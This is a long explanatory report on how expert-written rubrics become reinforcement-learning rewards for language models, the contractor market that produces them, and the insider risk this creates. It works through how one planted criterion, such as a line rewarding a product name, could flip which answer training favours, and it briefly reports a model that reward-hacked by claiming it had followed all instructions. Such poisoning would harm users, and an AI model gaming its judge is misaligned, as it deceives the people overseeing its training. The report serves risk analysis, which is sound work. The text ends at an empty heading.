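# Expert-written grading rubrics for AI training and the risk from insiders

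## How an expert's checklist becomes a training signal

In language model training, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer to a prompt. An answer either meets or fails each criterion, such as "states a safe starting dose" or "names the statute that governs the claim". AI laboratories pay doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals to write these lists, mostly through data vendors, which recruit and manage the experts as contractors and sell their work on. During training, a second language model, called the judge (or, in some papers, the verifier), decides which criteria each answer meets. A formula turns those decisions into one number, the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to produce answers with higher rewards.

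The contractors who write this material, called contributors, therefore influence which responses a model learns to produce. One vendor, the San Francisco company Mercor, places tens of thousands of them with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to such work does harm deliberately, under pressure or through carelessness. How much harm one person could do depends on the steps by which an expert's text affects the finished model's parameters.

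### Why laboratories turned to rubrics

An AI lab can train models on code and mathematics without human graders. A program runs the tests, or compares the final answer with the known one, and returns pass or fail. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it let models become competent at programming by trial and error. Few other kinds of work give such clear feedback. A March 2026 investigation by The Verge and New York Magazine describes how AI companies set out to create tests for these other kinds of work, and have together paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what a good job looks like.

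There is no test suite for a legal memo. Two good memos can have almost no sentences in common, and a bad one can reach the right conclusion by relying on a case that a higher court has since overturned. Medical advice has the same problem, since an answer may give the right diagnosis but the wrong dose.

In laboratories' older method for open-ended work, human raters picked the better of two answers, and a reward model learned to predict their picks. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models learn to reward length, formatting and the quirks of particular raters, and that they need many comparisons. The reward model also doesn't show why one answer beat another. Written criteria had already been used in training as a partial remedy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces this approach to Constitutional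 AI, a 2022 method in which a fixed set of principles guides a model's feedback on answers, and to Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that used short natural-language rules as a direct reward for safe behaviour.

Gunjal and colleagues at the data vendor Scale AI developed the method in its present form. Before their paper, rubrics written for a single prompt were used mainly to test models. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues used such rubrics directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. They note that automatic checking is a special case of their method, in which the rubric has one criterion with a weight of one and an exact match replaces the judge. Their best variant outperformed a judge that scored each answer out of ten, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench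 and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

Experts wrote very few of the rubrics in that paper. For the main runs, language models generated about 20,000 rubrics for medicine and as many for science from reference answers. In a smaller comparison on HealthBench, training on the physicians' rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, compared with 35.9% for model-written rubrics with access to a reference answer and 32.0% for model-written rubrics without one. These are single figures for one small model, so the first two are best read as a tie. The results support the view that training needs expert knowledge from some source, but leave open whether experts have to write the criteria themselves.

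### From the expert's desk to the laboratory

In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen that a poet who writes a rubric does much the same thing as an English professor does before marking essays. In a CNN interview carried by ABC 17 News, he said the company had hired comedians from the Harvard Lampoon to write rubrics for jokes.

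The Verge and New York Magazine describe a Mercor project in which hundreds of contributors each wrote a prompt, then the ideal response, then a detailed checklist defining that response. Each task took several hours. Laboratories sometimes want rubrics only for prompts that their current model gets wrong, so contributors also spend time finding such prompts.

Gunjal and colleagues give a sample rubric, although a language model wrote this one. The prompt describes a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. Using the correct formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents each have a weight of 5. Explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first has a weight of 4, and showing the calculation has a weight of 3. A "pitfall" criterion with a weight of −1 applies to answers that leave out the risk of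 overcorrection.

The judge grades against the figure of 150 without checking it. Gunjal and colleagues want every criterion to be usable in isolation, without outside context or specialist knowledge. In *ARISE-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, six experts wrote rubrics on travel planning and academic research under similar instructions. Each criterion had to be a single assertion that a grader could verify independently, with an explicit condition for passing. Such rules make grading consistent, but they also mean that a judge following its instructions will apply a wrong dose just as it would a right one. Any correction has to come from a person or a separate check.

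That person is normally a reviewer, who checks contributors' work before delivery. Reviewers are often contractors too. Review can be informal. Longreads excerpts an essay by a screenwriter, Fowler, who took seven such jobs on four platforms between February and April 2026. She typed rubrics into an Airtable, an online table, and queued on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

The evidence for the laboratory's side of the path comes from Meta and its vendor Surge. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a project on following complicated instructions. A Surge annotator wrote each prompt and kept it only if a model failed on it. The same annotator then wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria, which went through several rounds of human review. Giving both jobs to one person kept the rubric close to the prompt's intent, but it also gave that person influence over both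 the question and the standard for answering it.

At Meta, He and colleagues used expert work from Surge to train two models, one that writes rubrics and one that judges answers against them. They trained the rubric generator, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, on thousands of expert rubrics so that it could write rubrics for new prompts. Its score for matching the experts' rubrics rose from 0.639 to 0.790, on a measure that penalizes both adding criteria the experts didn't write and missing ones they did. Surge's annotators also checked model answers against each criterion, marked it as met or not met, and gave a reason. The researchers trained the judge on those decisions, with about 5,000 prompts in a first stage and 14,000 in a second, and its agreement with human graders rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on the same type of score. The final training run then used prompts by Surge's writers,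 rubrics from the generator and decisions from the trained judge.

Once a generator writes the rubrics, no single rubric used in training can be traced to a single author. Provenance, the record of who wrote, edited and approved each piece of data, can then show only whose rubrics the generator learned from. An odd habit in one expert's rubrics might have little effect among thousands of others or appear in generated rubrics that the expert never saw. He and colleagues did not test for either outcome.

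Vendors deliver data in batches. According to The Verge and New York Magazine, a laboratory that finds its model weak at chemistry orders work from chemists, the vendor sends a batch, and the project stops until the laboratory has seen how the data affects the model. This is a limited check, because it measures the effect of the batch as a whole.

### From yes-or-no decisions to a reward

The judge's output is a row of decisions, one per criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns them into a reward:

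$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it does not. The formula adds the weights of the positive criteria that the answer meets and the absolute weights of the negative criteria that it avoids, then divides by the sum of all absolute weights, so the result always lies between 0 and 1. Negative weights are optional. The datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used have none, and in their main experiments Gunjal and colleagues turned pitfalls into positive statements such as "the response avoids misinformation".

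Take an invented rubric for a question about persistent heartburn:

- +5: lists the warning signs that call for a doctor at once
- +4: explains the common causes
- +3: suggests changes to meals and sleep
- +3: says when to seek a follow-up
- −5: tells the reader to stop a prescribed medicine

The absolute weights add up to 20. Answer A meets the first three criteria and avoids the last, which gives 5 + 4 + 3 + 5 = 17, and a reward of 17/20 = 0.85. Answer B meets only the first two and avoids the last, so it earns 14/20 = 0.70. (A blank page would earn 0.25, for having told nobody to stop their medicine.)

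Suppose someone adds a sixth criterion, worth +5, for naming a certain product, which only Answer B does. The absolute weights now add up to 25. Answer A still has 17 points, but its reward falls to 17/25 = 0.68. Answer B now has 19 points, and its reward rises to 19/25 = 0.76. Training now favors B, although the two answers and the original five criteria are unchanged.

The effect of an extra line also depends on how the decisions on each criterion are combined. He et al. gave an answer a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. In their tests, this produced a better model than rewarding the fraction of criteria met, scoring 58.1 against 53.6 on their benchmark. Under this rule, a criterion's weight doesn't matter, because failing any one criterion reduces the reward to 0. A and B would both get 0 on the heartburn rubric, because neither mentions a follow-up. If the rubric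 included the product line, any answer that didn't name the product would also get 0.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall score from 1 to 10. Because this score isn't a sum over the criteria, a reviewer can't calculate how an added criterion would change it, and could find out only by running the judge with and without that criterion.

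### How GRPO compares answers

A training algorithm then uses the rewards to update the model. The papers by Gunjal and by Mahmoud both use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. The model under training writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the work of Gunjal and colleagues), and the judge scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. The update makes the wording of above-average answers more likely in future and that of below-average answers less likely. Such training usually also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

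The effect of a reward depends on the other answers in the group. Training makes an answer that scores 0.68 more likely if the group's average is lower than that, and less likely if it is higher.

Suppose that A and B make up the whole group. With the original rubric, the average score is 0.775, with A 0.075 above it and B 0.075 below. Dividing these differences by the spread gives A +1 and B −1. With the product criterion, the average is 0.72 and the signs swap. The gap between A and B is now only about half as wide (0.08 instead of 0.15), but the training signal is just as strong because dividing by the spread removes the difference in scale. The same principle holds in a group of 16, though the numbers are less stark.

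The update also applies to the whole answer, so when B wins, training reinforces everything in B, including the product name and its omission of meals and sleep.

An extra criterion affects training only when the model's own answers to a prompt differ on it. If all the answers in a group name the product, or none does, the criterion changes every reward in the same way and leaves the standardised comparison unchanged. Each prompt also contributes only one small update among thousands, so the heartburn example shows how a preference can flip within a single group, but not that a finished model would recommend the product.

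### One prompt or many, training or test

The rubrics described so far are prompt-specific, meaning that each is written for a single prompt. A shared rubric applies the same grading instructions to many prompts. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) gives a small example in which the task is to rewrite search questions. Each rewrite gets a mark from 0 to 2 on the same four points: whether it keeps the question's intent, names the right entities, is specific, and is well formed. Experts labelled a random sample of 100 rewrites so that the researchers could check the judge before relying on it for the reward. Constitutional AI goes further and applies one list of principles to every input.

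Shared rubrics are cheaper and, going by the evidence so far, teach less. When Gunjal and colleagues used a fixed list of generic criteria for all prompts, such as that a response be concise and contain correct information, the model did worse than with prompt-specific rubrics, because generic lines miss what a given question requires. Pipelines can mix the two. He and colleagues added two standing criteria to every rubric in their run, one against self-praise in the answer and one against cut-off endings, after the model had begun to write that it had followed all instructions in order to win over the judge. (That is reward hacking, a model's learning to raise its reward without doing the task better.)

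An insider can directly affect more answers by adding a bad line to a shared rubric, which applies to every prompt, than to a prompt-specific rubric, which applies to only one. Any wider effect of a bad line in a prompt-specific rubric depends on how far the model generalizes from it. But far fewer people need access to a shared rubric, and because it is short and constantly used, someone is more likely to notice a mistake in it.

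A rubric that a laboratory uses only in tests does not change the model's parameters, though it can influence decisions such as which version to release. But test rubrics are easy to reuse for training. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 HealthBench prompts for testing and used about 3,500 of the others for training, along with the physicians' criteria. *AdvancedIF* came out as a benchmark in November 2025. By March 2026, *Autorubric* (2026) had taken 402 of its prompts, with an average of 7.44 expert criteria each, and trained a small open model on four fifths of them. The average score on the remaining fifth rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The gain is modest, and the researchers used that same fifth to pick the best checkpoint, so it is weak evidence that the model improved. The low cost of the judge, about 12 dollars for the whole run, is good evidence that reuse is easy. An expert who writes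 a rubric for a published test cannot know whether someone will later use it to train a model.

### What each role can read and change

Contributors usually work with very little context. CBS News's *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* reports that job postings seldom name the AI developer and that workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Managers on Mercor projects speak only of "the client" and give each project a code name. Vendors also divide the labour among teams. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Tampa, says in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* that her team of 40 on a Mercor project writes prompts based on fictional cases, while another team reviews the model's answers and a third adds further information.

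| Role | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | Project instructions, the prompt, sample answers from a model, their own rubric | The prompt, criteria, weights and ideal answer in their own tasks |
| Reviewer | The same instructions, and rubrics by several contributors | Wording and weights before delivery, and whether a rubric passes |
| Vendor's project staff | All rubrics in the project, contributors' names and records, the client's requirements | Instructions, who works on the project, what goes into a batch |
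| Laboratory's training staff | Delivered rubrics, the judge's decisions, the rewards, the trained model | Any criterion or weight, shared rubrics, the judge, the reward formula |
| Judge (a model) | The prompt, the answer and the rubric | The decision on each criterion |

The contributor's row is based on workers' accounts and published projects. The rows for vendor and laboratory staff are inferred from what those jobs involve, and access will differ between companies. If the table is roughly right, the person who knows why a line is in a rubric never sees how it affects the model, and those who can see the effect may not know who wrote the line.

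### Four kinds of insider

A malicious contributor deliberately plants a line in a rubric for money, out of a grievance, or to help a company, cause or state. A coerced contributor may write the same line, but acts for someone else because of threats, debt, blackmail or state pressure. The coerced contributor can be a real expert with a spotless record, which makes them useful to whoever applies the pressure.

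Careless contributors mean no harm, but they copy outdated guidelines, give trivial points too much weight, or let a chatbot do the writing. Mercor's spokeswoman said in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* (2026) that the company has caught some contractors using AI in their work, which is partly why it requires time-tracking software. Impostors use false credentials or another person's account to pass as the expert the vendor believes it has hired. Even those who want only the hourly rate may write criteria in a field they don't know.

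The usual checks work much better against some of these people than others. Mercor starts with a video interview conducted by an AI system, and asks a small percentage of applicants to share their screens. An interview can expose an impostor but does little against coercion, which may begin months after hiring. Monitoring software that records how long someone types cannot show whether the dose is right. The rubric itself gives few clues either. The product line in the heartburn rubric could have come from a contributor who took a bribe, one pressured by a creditor, a doctor who recommends a single brand out of habit, or an impostor who copied from an advertisement. A reviewer who sees only the text cannot tell whether to correct an error, dismiss a fraud or get somebody help.

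## The market for expert rubric writers, 2024 to 2026

*Feeding the machine*, a December 2025 article in The Verge, traces the trade in AI training data from low-paid labelling to the professionals who now write rubrics. In the early 2010s, AI researchers got much of their data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where thousands of people labelled pictures of dogs and cats for pennies. Scale AI built its own platform, Remotasks, where workers drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones for self-driving cars. After ChatGPT came out, laboratories needed people to rate chatbot answers. Some of this work required expertise that labelling images did not, such as medical training to judge medical advice.

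Edwin Chen founded Surge AI as a more selective alternative to the vendors that had sent him mislabelled data when he was a data scientist at Google, Twitter and Facebook. Better raters cost more, and Surge paid around $30 an hour. In 2024 it reportedly took in more than $1 billion, ahead of Scale's reported $870 million.

Mercor entered the business the same year. Foody and two school friends had founded it in 2023 to help start-ups hire programmers overseas, using language models to read résumés and conduct interviews. Early in 2024, Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. When the engineers complained about missed payments, Foody decided to bypass Scale and deal directly with the laboratories.

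People in the industry told The Verge that by late 2025 laboratories were ordering tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. Writers said they often spent ten hours or more on one. At ten hours each and $90 an hour, 10,000 rubrics would cost $9 million in pay alone. Investors and industry insiders estimated that laboratories spent over $10 billion on training data in 2025, with about five companies accounting for most of it. Nobody has good statistics, and some of the people making these estimates profit from a growing market.

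### The vendors compared

Turing and Handshake, like Mercor, began by matching people with jobs. Turing was a staffing agency until OpenAI approached it in 2022. Handshake, which Garrett Lord co-founded in 2014 as a job site for students and recent graduates, opened its AI data business in early 2025. That June, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. Rival laboratories no longer trusted Scale to be neutral and took their orders elsewhere, and demand at Handshake tripled overnight. All three companies already knew how to recruit, but checking what a cardiologist or a tax lawyer has written is a different skill, and there is much less public information about how well they do it.

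The vendors' sizes are hard to compare because the figures come from different dates and sources. Josh Dzieza reported the companies' own claims about their workforces in his March 2026 investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine. The valuations come mainly from Advisor Perspectives' February 2026 column *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* and NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026). Handshake's latest revenue figure comes from two people familiar with its finances, cited in The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

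| Vendor | Contributors | Revenue | Valuation | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | About 30,000 a week (March 2026) | $3 billion, annualised (November 2026) | $20 billion (November 2026) | Dzieza; NDTV |
| Surge AI | No figure | Over $1 billion (2024) | $25 billion (2025); about $24 billion (November 2026) | *Feeding the machine*; Advisor Perspectives; NDTV, from Forbes |
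| Scale AI | Over 700,000 graduates (March 2026) | $870 million (2024) | About $29 billion (June 2025) | Dzieza; *Feeding the machine*; NDTV |
| Handshake | No figure | Nearly $1 billion, annualised (2026) | No figure | The Information |
| Turing | No figure | No figure | $2.2 billion (February 2026) | Advisor Perspectives, from PitchBook |

Scale's 700,000 and Mercor's 30,000 probably measure different things. Mercor's figure is for people at work in a given week, while Scale's is for graduates it says it has available. Surge's valuation is also uncertain. Chen funded the company himself. In 2025, Reuters reported that he was considering outside money for the first time, at a valuation of $15 billion, below the $25 billion in the table for the same year.

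Handshake passed $150 million in annualised revenue in November 2025, and The Information puts the figure for January 2026 at $550 million. Part of the increase may come from a change of measure, because the later figure is gross and includes the money Handshake pays to contributors.

### What Mercor's numbers measure

Investors valued Mercor at $250 million in September 2024 and $2 billion in February 2025, according to Sacra, an investment-research firm. Mercor (2025) announced that investors paid $350 million for shares in October 2025, at a valuation of $10 billion. A year later, the valuation doubled.

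Revenue rose even faster. In *LinkedIn for data labelers*, Sacra estimates that annualised revenue grew from $1 million to $50 million during 2024. Foody announced $500 million in September 2025, $2 billion in July 2026 and $3 billion that November. These figures are extrapolated from a recent period. The last is twelve times the $250 million in gross sales that Foody reported for the latest month. Contributors receive 60–70% of what Mercor bills, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (2026), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. If that share still holds, Mercor keeps about $0.9–1.2 billion of the $3 billion, before its other costs.

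Published figures for Mercor's average pay range from $85 to $90 an hour, possibly because pay rose over time. Data Phoenix's *Mercor raises 350m at 10b valuation* gave $85 in late 2025. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, January 2026) cited $86 from Mercor's website. More recently, Mercor's home page listed an "average contracted rate" of $90.

Mercor may also be averaging contracted rates in some figures and pay per hour worked in others. Suppose a lawyer signs a contract at $150 an hour and works two hours, while someone tagging videos signs at $16 an hour and works 40. The average contracted rate is $83, and the average pay per hour worked is about $22. Both averages would be correct, but only the second is close to the rate for most of the hours worked.

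Advertised rates vary just as widely. Angelo found Mercor jobs paying from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's *Economics and Finance Experts* listing offers $100 to $130. An average of these rates would be a poor estimate of what the writer of a particular medical or legal rubric earned.

Mercor's figure of 30,000 contractors is also ambiguous. A spokesperson told Angelo that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them based in the United States. Dzieza reports that Mercor gives about the same number for people working in a single week. On a page about the company, Mercor claims more than five million "domain experts", which probably includes everyone who ever signed up. The weekly number matters most for insider risk because people with idle accounts don't write rubrics.

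Data Phoenix reported that more than 30,000 contractors were paid a total of $1.5 million a day in late 2025. That is a rough average of at most $50 each per day, or about 35 minutes of work at $85 an hour. Angelo reports that some people log 40 hours a week or more, so many others must have had almost no work.

### From advert to finished rubric

Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One of them, "Katya", had moved from journalism into content marketing and lost that work to automation. On LinkedIn she found an advert from a firm called Crossing Hurdles for copywriting paying at least $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor and an on-camera interview with an AI named Melvin. She closed the tab, but a few weeks later, still out of work, she went back and did the interview.

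Melvin, a male voice without a face, asked specific questions about her résumé. Some weeks later, Mercor made her an offer on the condition that she sign the contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Dzieza doesn't say what the background check covered. Angelo reports that Mercor staff look over the AI interviews before hiring.

Others heard about the work from friends or colleagues. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes finding Mercor through a comment in an unofficial Facebook group for Writers Guild members. The comment promised $150 an hour and appeared among posts from writers who were in debt and looking for food banks. Mercor now pays contributors who recommend the work 20% of a recruit's earnings, up to four times the hourly rate of the recruit's first job, or $400 for a $100-an-hour job.

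Katya joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. On other projects, vendors split the work, so that some contributors write only rubrics, others write the ideal answer from a finished rubric, and others explain each step towards that answer as if it were a chatbot's internal reasoning. A mistake in a rubric can therefore spread to the ideal answer and the explanation, even though three people have handled the task.

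The most elaborate projects start with what Mercor calls world-building. A team of bankers, lawyers or consultants plays the staff of an imaginary company, with its own email accounts and calendars, and produces a hundred or more documents. One team worked on a mining company that was considering building data centres. A second team then uses the documents to set tasks that a model fails, and writes rubrics for them. Workers saw references to "Management Consulting World No. 133", so there may be hundreds of such teams. The rubric writers depend on facts that strangers made up, and a reviewer would have to check each criterion against the original documents.

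A program called Insightful tracks working time to the second. If a few minutes pass without typing, it displays a message asking whether the person is working, and Mercor can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Vendors say such software catches AI use and gives them an accurate count of hours.

Workers under pressure soon got around Insightful by switching it off. "Chris", a reality television producer, paused it while he read instructions and kept working unpaid when he ran over the target time, because he feared losing his place if he worked slowly. A retail expert switched it off to get help from chatbots. Both would appear in the log as gaps, so a conscientious worker can look like a cheat, and the log offers little evidence of who or what did the writing during a gap.

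Monitoring also creates records that need protection. After a data breach at Mercor in March 2026, plaintiffs alleged that the company had shared monitoring data with clients, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor disputed the lawsuits' claims and called them speculative.

### Who checks the rubrics

Katya's finished tasks went to other workers for review. Dzieza mentions people whose job is to grade rubrics, but doesn't give their pay, their instructions or the number of rubrics they handle.

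Mercor has advertised for expert rubric writers under the title "Rubrics Evaluator (Professional experience)". That listing has closed, and the company now directs applicants to its *Management Consulting Expert* listing, a standing pool that it says covers the same expertise. Consultants in the pool are independent contractors, and past projects paid $90 to $120 an hour. Joining requires a résumé, a background check and a short AI interview. The application and interview together take about 20 minutes.

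The work ranges from writing a case and its reference answer to grading a model's market estimates and identifying answers that look clean but would fail a partner's review, so the same pool supplies both authors and graders. The redirect suggests that Mercor finds its rubric reviewers in the same way. If so, a reviewer isn't necessarily senior to the author or more strictly vetted.

Remotive's *Pricing Economics Expert Evaluator @Mercor* advertises a related job that pays $80 to $120 an hour and requires at least five years' experience. Evaluators work independently, choose their own hours, and grade AI-generated work against rubrics that someone else has written. They might notice an absurd criterion, but their task is to find errors in the output.

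Mercor's own employees could not do most of the checking either. Outlook Business reports that the company has about 400 full-time staff and pays contractors more than $4 million a day. At $90 an hour, that pays for about 44,000 hours of work a day. If all 400 employees spent an eight-hour day only reviewing, they would have under five minutes for each hour of contractors' work. Contractors must therefore do most of whatever review takes place, unless Mercor leaves it to software.

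The published material doesn't show how many reviewers see each rubric, how often they reject one, or whether they check facts as well as format. It also doesn't show whether reviewers at Surge, Scale, Turing and Handshake work under the same terms. These gaps matter more than the hourly rate. A retired surgeon paid $90 an hour could catch a wrong dose in a minute if someone has asked her to check doses and she has enough time.

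Workers in several professions told Dzieza that managers in their twenties, some just out of university, gave contradictory instructions. Chris said that contributors who asked for help on Slack might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and be told to use their own judgment. Those who judged wrongly could lose their place. When instructions conflict, a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a criterion was written carelessly or in an honest attempt to follow one of the instructions.

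### Secrecy and short notice

Contributors who work out which laboratory they are writing for are not allowed to tell anyone, including colleagues on the same project. They are so afraid of breaking this rule that they disguise even the projects' code names. In public forums, people on a project called "Raven" called it "Poe".

The secrecy helps security somewhat, because someone who wants to influence a particular company's model may not know when they are working on it. But it keeps honest contributors from warning the company about a bad rubric, or from asking someone on another project whether they have seen the same odd criterion. According to Mercor's current consulting listing, the invitation to a specific project names the client, so either Mercor has relaxed the rule since Dzieza's interviews or the practice differs between projects.

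Katya's first project stopped two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Her next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. On that project, managers announced new tasks at half an hour's notice, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out.

Surge's platform, Data Annotation Tech, often dismisses workers without telling them. They log in and find no tasks, which workers call "the dash of death". This is a harsh way to lose an income, but it leaves angry workers no time to do damage before their tasks are gone.

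Some of the uncertainty starts with the laboratories. A senior employee at a large data company told Dzieza that laboratories tell vendors little, that vendors therefore tell contributors little, and that a cancelled purchase can leave a thousand trained people without work. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She attributed many of the complaints to people who had expected something like a full-time job. In the essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler reports that Mercor told her it tries to give as much notice as possible, and that other companies said roughly the same.

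High turnover makes it harder to build trust in a contributor. A vendor that sees only three days of someone's work has little to compare an unusual rubric with. The contributor can't make up for this short record with references, because the confidentiality agreement forbids describing earlier projects in any detail.

### Falling pay and the Musen project

Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew while pay and the time allowed shrank. Katya's third project resembled her first, except that she now also had to find prompts that the model failed, in the same time and for $8 an hour less. The retail expert who turned to chatbots had seen her target time per task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

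Shorter time targets are the most direct threat to quality in these accounts. If a careful rubric takes ten hours, as writers told The Verge, someone with three and a half will probably skip something. Source checks are a likely omission, because the finished text doesn't show whether the writer did them. But tasks vary, and writers may get faster with practice, so the cuts alone don't prove that the rubrics got worse. Dzieza doesn't report any comparison of their quality before and after the cuts.

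The best-known pay cut affected a Mercor project for Meta called Musen. About 5,000 people were tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the work would last until the end of 2025, but in early November a representative said it would end because of "scope changes". Mercor removed the workers from its Slack and then invited them to a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour.

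Those who accepted found that the job was the same but paid 24% less. Mercor had deleted the Slack support channel and all but two of the others, and had switched off private messages between workers. Workers had no team leaders to ask. When someone emailed support, the message went to more than a thousand people on the project, many of whom replied to everyone. Workers also complained on Mercor's Reddit forum, where company moderators quickly deleted the posts, and then on two forums of their own.

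The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote on Slack that Mercor wouldn't actively recruit in those states, but that people already on the project could stay at $16. Many did. Hagberg's reply about clients' changing needs explains why a project might end, but hardly explains why identical work should restart at a lower rate.

Musen is weak evidence about expert rubric writers, since tagging videos is closer to older labelling work. But it shows how quickly a vendor can cut thousands of contributors off from supervisors and from one another. A contributor on Nova who noticed a colleague entering false tags would have had few people to report it to.

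### The lawsuits over employment status

By March 2026, workers had filed three class actions against Mercor in six months. Others had sued Surge and Scale on similar grounds, and Scale was settling. The plaintiffs say that the vendors treat them as independent contractors while exercising "extraordinary control" over their work. Contractors get no overtime pay, paid leave or unemployment benefits. According to a December 2025 suit against Mercor, a worker accepted a project and then learned he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform.

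Plaintiffs filed another proposed class action in a California federal court in July 2026. They accuse a company that recruits AI trainers of misclassifying thousands of college students and others while controlling their assignments, pay and methods, according to *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026).

According to Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), Mercor, Surge, Scale and Turing present themselves as a kind of Uber for AI trainers. Glenn Danas, a partner at Clarkson, a law firm suing Mercor, also compares them with Uber, but thinks data workers are in some ways worse off than Uber drivers. Uber needs drivers in a particular city, where they can organise, whereas a data vendor can move the work to wherever people accept lower pay.

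The dispute also affects security, because the plaintiffs cite as signs of employment many of the controls a cautious vendor would use to prevent tampering, such as training people, supervising them closely and recording how they work. A vendor that wants to keep calling its workers contractors therefore has a legal reason to loosen supervision. This is an inference from the plaintiffs' argument, and Mercor's use of Insightful suggests that the lawsuits have not deterred all monitoring. A vendor could also resolve the conflict by hiring its reviewers as employees.

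### Resentment without evidence of sabotage

Many of the people Dzieza interviewed were angry. One documentary maker described the work as digging his own grave. But Dzieza does not report anyone deliberately putting a false or biased criterion into a rubric. His sources admitted only to switching off the timer and using a chatbot, which they did to keep up with the work.

His interviews could easily miss sabotage, since few people would confess it to a journalist. They may also overstate the resentment, because he spoke to only 30 people, about 0.1 per cent of Mercor's weekly workforce, and people with complaints have more reason to talk. Not all of the 30 were unhappy. Katya enjoyed her first project, and a playwright was making $10,000 a month. Contractors who spoke to the Advisor Perspectives columnist called the pay excellent, and one doubted they would ever earn as much again.

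Low or irregular pay makes carelessness more likely, because writers may rush to finish before the tasks run out. It can also make writers who are in debt easier to bribe or threaten, although those who depend on the next task to pay the rent also have a strong reason not to get caught. High pay doesn't remove the risk, because a well-paid consultant may still want to favour a former employer.

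## Two published expert rubric sets and how they were reviewed

Scale AI and Mercor have each published an account of how professionals wrote and reviewed a large set of rubrics. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes Scale's set, which covers law and finance. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) describes Mercor's APEX, which covers primary care medicine, corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Mercor later built a benchmark for AI agents, which use files, email and spreadsheets to finish a longer job. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) explains how experts made this benchmark, which leaves out medicine.

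All three are test sets, and their makers had good reason to show the work at its best. The rubrics that vendors sell for training stay private, and their review may be stricter or looser. A laboratory buying a batch can demand extra checks, but reviewers have less time for each rubric when the order is for tens of thousands.

### Who wrote the rubrics

PRBench is the work of 182 experts. The lawyers all hold a JD, the American law degree, or its equivalent abroad. The finance experts needed a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years' experience. Scale checked their résumés and gave them a qualification test. They produced 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria, or about six tasks and 106 criteria each. (HealthBench, the physician-written benchmark, has 48,562 criteria.)

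Mercor used 137 experts for APEX, who averaged more than seven years in their professions. Each had a 30-to-45-minute interview. Mercor then paid those who did well to take a one-to-two-hour test in writing prompts and rubrics, and it dropped weak performers during the project. The experts wrote 500 cases in all, an average of fewer than four each. The agent benchmark has 480 tasks written by 256 experts, who average 12.9 years of experience.

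A paid trial in rubric writing is harder for an impostor to pass than an interview because it tests the actual skill, but neither tests motive.

The average PRBench expert wrote about half a percent of the criteria, which limits how much one author could affect. Some may have written many more, since Akyürek and colleagues don't report how evenly the experts divided the work.

### What a criterion contains

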